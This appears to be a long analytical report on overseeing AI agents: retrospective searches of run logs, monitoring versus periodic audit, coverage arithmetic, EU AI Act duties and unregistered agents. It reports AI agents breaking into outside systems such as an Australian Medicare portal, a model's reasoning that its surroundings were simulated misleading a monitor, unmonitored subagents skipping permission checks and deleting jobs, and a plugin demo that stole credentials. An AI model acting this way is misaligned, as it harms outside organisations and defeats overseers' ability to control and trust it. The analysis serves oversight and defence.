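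Anthropic meant to search every cyber evaluation in which Claude could have reached the internet. But because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched therefore didn't include every run it had meant to cover.

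The January run was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. A company that deleted evaluation records after 90 days would no longer have had the evidence.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and subagents' logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed more than 800 working years to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

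That is reassuring, but less than the size of the search suggests. Four known cases are a small test, and a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the wider search. METR may be able to provide a better check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks.

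### OpenAI's look-back and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's review is taking much longer, and the company expects it to last months. The review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, which carries a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, puts the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month.

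The best-documented case in this review concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

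OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

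Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June. In Australian time throughout, the interval was 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for up to 54 of those days, and for at least the other 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. A faster search would have shortened only the first period. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and concedes that it should have handled its response better. Tom's Hardware also points to OpenAI's new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". That would explain why this case was not among the six reports OpenAI published on 16 September.

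Services Australia had not itself detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the government's investigation to examine why.

Early reports from a retrospective review are probably best treated as provisional, especially where they describe what an agent did not touch or why it acted. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). The company's later public statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anthropic also revised its account. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It then reran the models from points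 in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It now regrets having made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote.

Some of the other Australian cases were hard to classify. Agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the material agents downloaded appears to have been public, although they had also tried to get around access controls. A search for "unauthorised access" returns cases like these alongside the break-ins, and someone has to decide which to report.

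The review is still producing new cases. On 29 September, about seven weeks after documenting the Medicare break-in, OpenAI discovered that in June its agents had also accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website. This time it informed the state government after a 48-hour review. Bot Mutiny describes the site as the sixth Australian government website to receive such a notice. A review this large evidently produces findings over months, so a company that waits until the end to notify anyone will leave some victims uninformed for most of that time.

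### New questions for old records

Despite these delays, a retrospective review can use what people have learned since the event. In April, Anthropic's staff did not know that some of its test machines could reach the internet, so they had no reason to check whether Claude was attacking real companies. The Hugging Face break-in gave them a reason, and they could check runs that had ended months earlier. A new rule in a live monitor would have applied only to later runs.

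Review can also connect events that look harmless alone. The failed requests to the Institute of Health and Welfare could pass for the routine probing that any public website receives, but in the agent's run they come just before the Medicare break-in. At the retailer, two instances of the support agent might each refund the same order on different days. Each run would contain one refund, so a reviewer would find the double refund only by searching both runs for the order number.

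Old incidents also make good tests of a monitor because the misbehaviour in them is real. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through several of its monitors. Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the last figure is low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Anthropic's new live monitors for sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after discovering the incidents, so this result is weaker evidence than success on new incidents would be.

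The monitor that reads completed runs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

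This seems to favour withholding an agent's reasoning from its monitor, but the internal research model's run is evidence for including it. The monitor flagged nothing in that run's messages, tool calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, at roughly double the cost. Anthropic says it will make the monitor more robust to biased reasoning, and in the meantime it has added a second classifier to its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

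## Continuous oversight and periodic audit compared

The most obvious difference between continuous oversight and periodic audit is how long a fault can last before anyone knows about it.

### How long a fault keeps running

Suppose auditors examine the records at the end of every interval of length T and then need a further time R to finish their review and report. A fault that starts on the first day of the interval waits almost the whole of T before the review begins, while one that starts on the last day hardly waits at all. If faults are equally likely to start at any point in the interval, the average wait is half of T, so the mean detection delay is:

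T/2 + R

For a quarterly audit, T is about 90 days. If the review takes 14 days, the mean delay is 45 + 14 = 59 days, and the delay for a single fault ranges from 14 to 104 days.

Suppose a faulty agent takes 100 actions an hour, day and night. If nobody responsible learns of the fault for 59 days, the agent takes 59 × 24 × 100 = 141,600 actions in that time. If a monitor raises an alert 30 minutes after the fault starts and a person reads it at once, the agent takes 50 actions before the fault is known.

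This comparison assumes that the agent never pauses, that the fault affects everything it does, and that the fault lasts until somebody hears of it and immediately stops the agent. An agent that worked only 40 hours a week would take about 34,000 actions in 59 days. The most important assumption is that both methods detect the fault.

Suppose instead that the monitor catches 80% of faults and the quarterly audit catches the rest. The mean number of actions per fault is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 141,600 = 28,360, nearly all of it from faults the monitor missed. Cutting the alert time from 30 minutes to one minute would lower the mean by about 40 actions, while raising the detection rate to 90% would lower it by about 14,000. So once a monitor is reasonably quick, the company should generally spend its money on catching more faults, unless a single action can do serious damage.

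Audits miss faults too. If each audit has a chance q of finding the fault, then on average (1 − q)/q audits fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another interval. The mean delay becomes:

T/2 + R + T × (1 − q)/q

The retailer's auditors, who read 300 runs a quarter, had about a 24% chance of seeing a wrong refund. Their mean delay is roughly 340 days, not 59. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the quarter in which the fault starts contains fewer wrong refunds to find.)

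More frequent audits help only up to a point, because the review itself takes time:

| Audit interval | Mean delay with a 14-day review | Actions at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 196.5 days | 471,600 |
| One quarter | 59 days | 141,600 |
| 30 days | 29 days | 69,600 |
| One week | 17.5 days | 42,000 |
| One day | 14.5 days | 34,800 |

When audits are less than about a month apart, a company gains more by speeding up the review than by auditing more often. A daily audit with a one-hour review has a mean delay of 13 hours, or 1,300 actions, and is hard to distinguish from monitoring.

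### The argument for control while agents run

Neither a fast alert nor a daily review can stop an action that has already happened. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that companies need runtime governance, in which they decide whether an agent may take an action before the agent takes it. They say existing controls suit employees, whom a company hires and registers, and conventional software services, which staff set up once and leave running for months. Agents differ from both in three respects.

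Agents are short-lived. If people have to register each instance by hand before it can act, they will either skip this step or find it so slow that they run their agents somewhere else.

Agents also choose their actions and fill in the details while running. A programmer can't list every call an agent will make by reading its code, as they could for a conventional service, so nobody can write a complete set of rules beforehand. Network rules don't solve this, because a rule that lets the support agent reach the payment system doesn't limit whom it pays or how much.

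Anyone at a company who can send requests to a model can create an agent. Because agents aren't set up centrally, the company has to find and count them rather than look up the total.

Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that better-behaved models and checks on code before release are not enough. Even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because its operator may have given it more access than intended.

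The point about choosing actions is a good reason to check actions as they happen, especially when they are hard to undo. The other two points do less to favour runtime control over review. A stored run outlasts the instance that produced it, so an auditor in October can examine an agent that existed for ten seconds in July. A system that grants agents permission has no effect on agents that never request it. Oswal and Cadeddu recognise this and treat discovery as a separate requirement, but their software for finding agents in a company's code is a tested library that their running system does not use yet. The fact that companies discover their agents is therefore a reason to search for them, and runtime control can only follow once the search has succeeded.

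Runtime control also has drawbacks. In Oswal and Cadeddu's experience, an agent connected to their system needs several times as much code as the same agent without it, although later agents can reuse most of that code. If the system signs a tamper-evident record before each action, actions have to queue for signatures. Signing shortly afterwards is faster, but for a brief period somebody could alter the record without leaving evidence.

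They also say their system would be the wrong choice for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the organisation, and will never have to prove its conduct to an outsider. Simple checks inside such an agent's own program are enough. An example would be an agent at the retailer that reads stock levels and posts them to a staff channel.

### The case for independent audit

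The people who run a monitor often also run the agents. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance so often fails. Rao and colleagues also report concerns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. If the retailer rewards its operations manager for having few alerts, the manager's easiest way to earn the reward is to make the monitor less sensitive. An outside auditor has no such target and can ask who changed the setting and why.

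Independence is worth less if the auditor has to rely on whatever records the company hands over. Oswal and Cadeddu's system links each record cryptographically to the ones before it, and an outsider can check the links with a separate tool. But an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only someone with an earlier copy could tell. Auditors should therefore collect copies regularly, perhaps monthly, instead of waiting until the audit begins. They also need to check for gaps, since records can be missing even if all those present are authentic.

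An auditor can test the monitor as well as the agents. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their components, which was supposed to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status depended on the absence of errors, and a component that does no work produces no errors. An auditor could have exposed the problem by planting an altered record and waiting for a warning. Quarterly audits would be a slow way to catch such failures, so companies would do better to plant a test case every day and have the auditor check that they do.

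Waiting also gives a reviewer facts that did not exist when the agent acted. Rao and colleagues, citing other research, write that the information needed to confirm whether a system's output was correct is often delayed, costly or unavailable. Suppose the support agent refunds a customer on Tuesday, and two weeks later the customer's bank also reverses the original payment, so the customer has received the money twice. An auditor can then compare both transactions, but on Tuesday even a perfect monitor would have had only the refund to check.

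Some harms become visible only across many decisions. Suppose the support agent refuses 8% of refund requests written in fluent English and 12% of equally valid requests written in poor English, and gives a plausible explanation each time. In a day with 20 requests from each group, the expected difference is less than one refusal, too small to distinguish from chance. Over a quarter with 2,000 requests from each group, the agent would be expected to refuse 160 of the fluent requests and 240 of the others, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Software could calculate this comparison continuously, but somebody would have to think of it first, and it would still need weeks of data. Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with incident reports, which work poorly when a harm is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case.

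Audit is also less intrusive in some respects. Auditors who read 300 of the quarter's 26,000 support runs see about 1%, while a monitor with full coverage processes every conversation. But the retailer has to keep all 26,000 runs for the auditors to sample from, whereas a monitor could in principle discard each run after checking it. So customers who worry about data theft might reasonably prefer the monitor.

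It isn't obvious which method costs less. The auditors spend 50 hours a quarter reviewing 300 runs at ten minutes each. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of the retailer's runs raises about 26 false alerts a quarter, which take less than five hours to read, but the retailer would also have to pay for computing and for connecting the agent to the monitor. The computing bill grows with traffic, whereas the auditors can estimate the error rate just as precisely from the same sample size.

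### How often to look

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how often systems should be monitored, whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether monitoring should follow a calendar or respond to particular events. Some wanted to look beyond incidents and follow systems over long periods. Other questions in the literature are what should trigger a new evaluation of a model and when evaluations can stop, for example once a more powerful model is in use. Rao and colleagues leave all of these questions open.

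The delay formula gives a partial answer for a given agent. The company decides how many faulty actions it could put right at an acceptable cost, then divides that number by the agent's speed to get the longest tolerable delay, D. If the audit reliably finds the fault, the longest delay is T + R, so the interval T should be no longer than D − R.

Suppose the retailer has an agent that drafts five product descriptions a day, and the retailer could tolerate 500 bad ones because staff can correct them. D is then 100 days. If each review takes 14 days, the retailer can audit every 86 days, so roughly quarterly audits are enough. If the retailer could tolerate 500 faulty actions from the agent that takes 100 actions an hour, D would be five hours, which is less time than the review alone takes, so no audit schedule would be frequent enough.

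Periodic review is therefore enough when an agent works slowly, its mistakes are easy to reverse, and the audit is likely to find them. Limiting what the agent can do also limits the damage between reviews. If the payment system caps the support agent's total refunds at £500 a day, a 59-day fault costs at most £29,500. The retailer may still find that too high, but it can compare the figure with the cost of a monitor. This comparison doesn't work for irreversible harms, such as publishing a customer's medical details, because even one may be too many.

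The formula assumes that faults start evenly through the interval, but many probably start when somebody changes the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that editing a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call, can change an agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same. If most faults start with a new model, prompt or tool, a short review a week after each change will find them much sooner than a quarterly audit. The quarterly audit would still be useful for faults that develop without any change to the agent, for instance because customers have started asking for different things.

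### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires elements of both methods, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list probably wouldn't cover the retailer's support agent, but it would generally cover an agent that screened job applicants for the retailer's Belgian shop.

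Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is long enough for a quarterly audit but may be too short for a look-back. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, came to light only in August.

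Deployers must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act also requires that the system be designed so a person can intervene or stop it safely. Providers have a separate duty, called post-market monitoring, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime.

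None of this clearly requires real-time monitoring. The Act sets no general limit on how long detection can take, and a deployer whose instructions called for a weekly check could presumably comply by checking weekly. Companies must normally report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so a company that takes three months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the logging and deployer duties. For systems with a listed purpose, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028. The reason given is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the post-market monitoring duty. But that duty covers only high-risk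 systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed, so in practice the duty is probably delayed too.

The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for post-market monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to choose how, and how often, they monitor.

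Older systems may escape these duties for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk agent on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Even new copies of the same type and model are exempt while the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant design change. Since developers replace models often, the answer could determine whether many older agents have to comply.

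For some high-risk systems, the Act also requires an outside assessment body to audit the provider's quality management periodically. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office authority over most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand access to these systems, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to retain data the office needs to assess compliance. A retention order could preserve records of runs that the company would otherwise delete, provided the office issues it in time.

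Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If each review takes 14 days, an annual audit detects a fault about 197 days after it arises, on average. Annual audits can test whether a company's safeguards work, but they are much too slow to limit the damage from a particular faulty agent.

Rao and colleagues cite memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, as a source of continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. For AI it classes as high-impact, the memorandum calls for ongoing monitoring, including testing and periodic human review where feasible. The memorandum again combines the two methods and leaves agencies to decide how often to check.

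### Whether the law requires an inventory

The AI Act creates a public EU database that records AI systems rather than each running agent. Providers must register most high-risk systems with a listed purpose, as well as systems with a listed purpose that they have judged not to be high-risk. The amendment shortened the entry for this second group but kept the requirement to register. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but private companies that only use one generally need not. If forty companies each ran fifty instances of the same recruitment agent, the database could show one entry for 2,000 running instances.

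The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Its registration duty would therefore not normally cover the agents that laboratories run in training and internal evaluations, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

M-25-21 comes closer to an inventory because agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year. But they list use cases, such as "answering benefit claimants' questions", and one use case may involve a single agent or several hundred. If an agency updated its list only once a year and new uses began evenly through the year, a new use would go unlisted for about six months on average. An agent that started in February and finished in June might never appear.

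## What a monitor of known agents misses

Checking known agents more often does not reveal what an unmonitored agent is doing. The retailer's monitor would raise no alert about the invoice script even if it emptied the folders instead of tidying them.

A monitor receives data only from the agents that somebody has connected to it, so a lack of alerts about any other agent is not evidence that the agent is behaving well. A company that wants to make a claim about all its agents therefore needs an inventory that includes those the monitor doesn't cover.

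Oswal and Cadeddu extend the argument to other controls. A company can verify an agent's identity only if the agent presents itself, rule on a request only if the agent makes one, and record an agent's actions only if the agent reports them. Agents outside the company's control are the least likely to do these things, so a company that governs only the agents it knows about governs what Oswal and Cadeddu call "the compliant subset".

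### How much silence is worth

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given month, and the monitor detects 95% of the faults in connected agents. If a month passes without an alert about a connected agent, the chance that it had a fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. For an unconnected agent the chance stays at 10%, because the monitor would not have raised an alert whether or not there was a fault.

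The same reasoning applies to a whole company. Suppose it has 100 agents, 80 of them connected, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a month. Before looking at any alerts, the company can be 37% confident that none of its agents had a fault. A month without alerts raises that to 79%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 82%, since nearly all the remaining doubt concerns the 20 unconnected agents. If there were 200 unconnected agents instead of 20, the company could be only 13% confident after a month without alerts, but its alert screen would look the same. So a company that doesn't know how many unconnected agents it has can't work out how confident a month without alerts should make it.

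Critics raised this problem after Anthropic's evaluation break-ins. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the company as arguing that its automated monitoring would have revealed models badly out of control. He replies that Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, similarly complains that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The criticism is fair for evaluations, where Anthropic mostly checked samples, but weaker for the internal coding agents, which Anthropic did monitor.

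### The share of incidents a monitor detects

If incidents occur evenly across all agent activity, the share that the monitor detects is:

coverage × detection rate

With 80% coverage and a 95% detection rate, the monitor detects 76% of incidents. Raising the detection rate to 99% brings the total to only 79%, while raising coverage to 95% brings it to 90%. Even with a perfect detection rate, the monitor can't detect more than 80% of incidents unless more agents are connected to it.

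Improving a monitor's detection rate sometimes helps more than extending its coverage. A monitor that covers 95% of agents and detects 50% of the incidents among them catches 47.5% of all incidents. Connecting the remaining agents would raise that to 50%, whereas improving the detection rate to 60% would raise it to 57%. Some companies may well be in this position, given the trial in which Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

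The formula also assumes that unmonitored agents cause incidents at the same rate as monitored ones. Suppose they cause them r times as often for the same amount of activity. If c is coverage and d is the detection rate, the share detected becomes:

d × c / (c + r(1 − c))

If a monitor covers 80% of activity and incident rates are equal, monitored agents cause 80 incidents for every 20 caused by unmonitored agents. If unmonitored agents cause incidents three times as often, those 20 become 60, and monitored agents account for 80 of 140 incidents, or 57%. The monitor detects 95% of those 80, or about 54% of all incidents.

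| Coverage and detection rate | Same incident rate | Unmonitored agents three times as often | Unmonitored agents a third as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | 76% | 54% | 88% |
| 80% and 99% | 79% | 57% | 91% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 82% | 93% |

The value of r therefore matters more than most improvements to the monitor. For simplicity, these figures treat unmonitored and unregistered agents as the same group, although a registered agent can also lack a monitor.

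### Whether unregistered agents are riskier

Neglect is one reason to expect more incidents from unregistered agents. If nobody knows about an agent, nobody reviews its permissions or updates its instructions. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* describes a similar case at the company. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started unmonitored subagents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs, which is how the company learned of the subagents. This kind of overlap between missing monitoring and missing permission checks would push r above one.

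People may also keep an agent off the list because they expect somebody to refuse it. An inventory that relies on people to declare agents would also miss any that other agents start without a person knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that these companies' internal agents could launch a small group of agents this way, which it calls a minimal "rogue deployment", and that they might have a reason to. The study doesn't establish how often this happens.

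The unregistered agents may instead be mostly small ones doing minor jobs. An agent that needs powerful access generally has to get it from somebody, and that person may insist on registration. The retailer's support agent can move money and deals with thousands of strangers, some of whom will try to trick it. The invoice script works on one employee's folders, and that employee would probably notice if a folder disappeared.

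A company can't easily tell whether unregistered agents cause more incidents by counting past ones. Suppose unregistered agents cause incidents three times as often as registered agents, but the company learns of only 20% of their incidents, compared with 95% for registered agents. For the same amount of activity, it would count 0.6 incidents from unregistered agents for every 0.95 from registered ones, and might wrongly conclude that the unregistered agents were safer.

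### What to count

The formula's result depends on the unit a company uses to measure coverage. Suppose the retailer has four agents. It monitors the support agent and an agent that posts stock levels to a staff channel, but not the Belgian copy of the support agent or the invoice script. The script runs rarely, but each run is long.

| Agent | Monitored | Runs a week | Tokens per run | Can move money or delete files |
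|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Yes | 1,990 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Stock agent | Yes | 500 | 1,000 | No |
| Belgian copy | No | 200 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Invoice script | No | 10 | 200,000 | Yes |

The monitor covers 92% of runs, 78% of tokens, half of the agents, and a third of the agents that can move money or delete files. With a 95% detection rate, the simple formula gives a share of incidents detected between 32% and 88%, depending on which coverage figure the retailer uses.

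The right unit to count is the one whose instances are most nearly equal in their risk of an incident. If that is true of runs, the retailer should count runs. If most of the harm comes from agents that can move money or delete files, it should count those agents or, better, the actions they take with those permissions. A company that isn't sure which unit to use should publish figures for several, because anyone who picks a single figure will be tempted to pick the highest.

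A monitor that misses 0.1% of 10 million runs misses 10,000 runs, and all of them could come from one team whose software nobody connected to the monitor.

A coverage figure for one kind of work also doesn't apply to any other kind. The coverage OpenAI reported for its coding-agent monitor, for instance, doesn't extend to training or evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic described automatic monitoring of "Claude Code use", which is limited to a single product. In April, it said it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage. At the end of August, it acknowledged that its work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The break-ins it had disclosed in July happened in a third party's test environment, so even complete monitoring of Claude Code would not have covered them.

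Sampling makes coverage even harder to interpret. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* describes two monitors of the company's internal traffic. One reads every output of a certain type from common agent software, but far less of other traffic. The other reads between 0.02% and 25% of traffic, depending on its type, and about half of the text from common agent software reaches it at some point. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. A count of agents would class an agent in that traffic as monitored, even though the monitor reads only one item in 500. If an incident involved 100 items and the monitor picked items independently, it would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

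### When nobody has the total

Each of these units needs a total, which organisations often don't have. A participant in the NIST workshops described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. Rao and colleagues explain that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still send some queries to services through their personal accounts. Workshop participants also said they couldn't see what outside suppliers' applications would do with their data.

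Model developers can't simply supply the missing total. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the company deploying it monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and tells the developer. The retailer's model supplier could count the requests on the retailer's account, but it couldn't tell which came from the support agent and which from an employee's script unless the requests carried reliable labels. Rao and colleagues describe the use of agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature.

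These practitioners' accounts describe a difficulty, but they don't show how much of the total any particular company is missing. They do suggest that a company quoting a precise coverage figure should also explain how it determined the denominator.

### Watching a point that every agent must pass

A company might not need a list of its agents if it monitored a point that every agent has to pass through. Every agent needs a language model, so the company could send all model requests through a single server, called a model gateway, and monitor the traffic there. If the invoice script used the retailer's account with a model supplier, the gateway would record the script's requests and the commands the model sent back, even though nobody had registered the script.

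For many companies, a gateway would probably improve coverage more than asking employees to declare their agents, but it records only the requests that pass through it. It would miss an employee using a personal account on a personal phone, or a purchased application that calls a model from its supplier's servers. It would also miss an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on a laptop without sending requests over the network. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that tracking open-weight models was a challenge in itself.

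A gateway may also be unable to tell agents apart. If ten scripts share one access key, their requests appear to come from a single caller. The monitor could still flag a dangerous command, but somebody would have to find out which script issued it and who could stop it. An inventory would make that search much quicker.

Companies can close the other routes in some places. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so an agent there should have only the connections that staff have allowed. The retailer could do the same on its servers, but not on its employees' phones.

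A company can control the route that requests take to a model and still not check them. Anthropic runs its own models, so it is better placed than most companies to monitor every request, but a single setting disabled both the filters and their logging for 133 million contractor chats. Thezvi also quotes the company's admission that its monitoring of completed runs still doesn't cover all employees, or all usage on clusters with very sensitive resources. Anthropic is now building controls into the systems that run its models internally, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

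A company that relies on a gateway therefore has to show that all its model traffic passes through the gateway and that the monitor reads it. It could start by comparing the model supplier's bill with the gateway's records. If the supplier charged for 50 million tokens and the gateway recorded 40 million, a fifth of the billed tokens bypassed the gateway. This comparison would still miss personal accounts and local models.

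In effect, a gateway replaces a list of agents with a list of routes. This is usually an improvement, because a company has fewer routes than agents and the routes change less often. But the company still needs evidence that the list of routes is complete, as it would for a list of agents.

### Monitoring only the riskiest agents

Another objection is that complete coverage wastes reviewers' limited time on harmless agents, and that a company should concentrate on the agents that could do the most damage. The arithmetic supports this if risk is very uneven. Suppose 10% of agents cause 90% of incidents. A monitor that covered only those agents, with a 95% detection rate, would detect about 86% of all incidents. Covering 80% of agents without regard to risk, at the same detection rate, would detect 76%.

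To do this, the company has to know which agents make up the 10%, but it can rank only the agents it knows about. The retailer would put the support agent above the stock agent and leave out the invoice script, which can delete any file its owner can. If all the high-risk agents were equally risky and two in ten were missing from the list, the share detected would fall from 86% to 68%.

Past alerts are a poor guide to the ranking, because an agent without a monitor has never produced an alert. Workshop participants mentioned this kind of error to Rao and colleagues and called it the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

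The retailer would do better to start with the systems agents could damage. It could list the most sensitive ones, such as the payment system and the shared files, and then look for everything that can change them. This takes less work than a full inventory and could support a narrower claim, such as that the retailer monitors every agent that can issue refunds. That claim still requires a complete list of the agents with that permission. The retailer can't build that list from accounts alone, because some agents use their owners' credentials.

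The objection is right about where to begin. Starting there can make the list much shorter, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

A company with a complete list of its agents may still misjudge the risks. Anthropic knew it was running evaluations and monitored some of the high-risk ones in real time, but it still missed the break-ins for months. An inventory alone would not have prevented this, since the company already knew about the evaluations. The evidence from Anthropic therefore shows the danger of low coverage more strongly than the danger of an incomplete inventory. The deleted jobs are closer to an inventory problem, because the subagents were running without the company's knowledge.

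### What auditors can add

Auditors who sample only from the inventory will miss the same unlisted agents as the monitor, and a periodic assessment can be reassuring while a large gap is open. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, the contractor chats had been running without filters for about nine months, and the company hadn't yet noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* retroactively downgraded the verdict on known types of chemical and biological weapons.

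Auditors can, however, consult independent records, such as the retailer's payment ledger. In the contractor case, Anthropic still had transcripts of the chats. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing.

The auditors should also ask how the company knows that its records are complete. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that software exporting a set of records mark the set as incomplete whenever it can't determine whether the set is complete. Their own software once got this wrong, and they corrected it. Companies could likewise report their monitoring coverage as unknown if they don't know how many agents they have.

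Independent records may show that an agent existed without showing why it acted. Anthropic concluded that the subagent that deleted the jobs had probably meant to delete only its own, but the company can't confirm this because no monitor recorded the run.

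## How agents come to run unregistered, and how many do

Canale and Soulis expect the largest number of unapproved agents to come from well-meaning employees who want to get more done and often don't know that their employer has a policy on AI. An agent can also go unregistered without any employee having decided to start it.

### Where unregistered agents come from

The simplest case is a tool that an employee installs. A developer at the retailer might put Claude Code on her laptop to fix one bug, find it useful and keep it. The security company Snyk analysed nearly 10,000 developer environments, and Canale and Soulis report that 43% of the developers ran two or more AI coding tools. About half had at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Snyk found such servers outside companies' central inventories. Its sample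 included early adopters, so other developers may well use fewer agents.

An employee can also write an agent, as the one in accounts did with the invoice script. A coding agent can now produce those forty lines for somebody who can't program. In a McKinsey survey that Canale and Soulis cite, almost a third of respondents said their employer had passed up a software purchase because its own staff could build the product with such tools. A program built this way leaves no contract or invoice, and it doesn't go through procurement, where somebody might have asked what it does.

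Agents in purchased software can also go unregistered, because suppliers add them to products their customers already have. Suppose the retailer bought a customer database in 2023. In 2026 the supplier adds an agent that answers emails and edits customer records, and a marketing manager turns it on in the settings. The IT department has already approved the database and has no new purchase to review. In *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that researches cloud security, includes settings like this among the ways agents arrive without formal procurement.

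Agents can create other agents because they act with their users' permissions. An employee might ask a coding agent to have a sales summary ready every Monday. The agent writes a script that calls a language model, gives it access to the sales files and schedules it to run each week. The employee receives the summary and may never learn that a second agent exists. The security company CrowdStrike staged a demonstration of a related risk, in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin set up an MCP server that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. The demonstration shows that an agent can add such software unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

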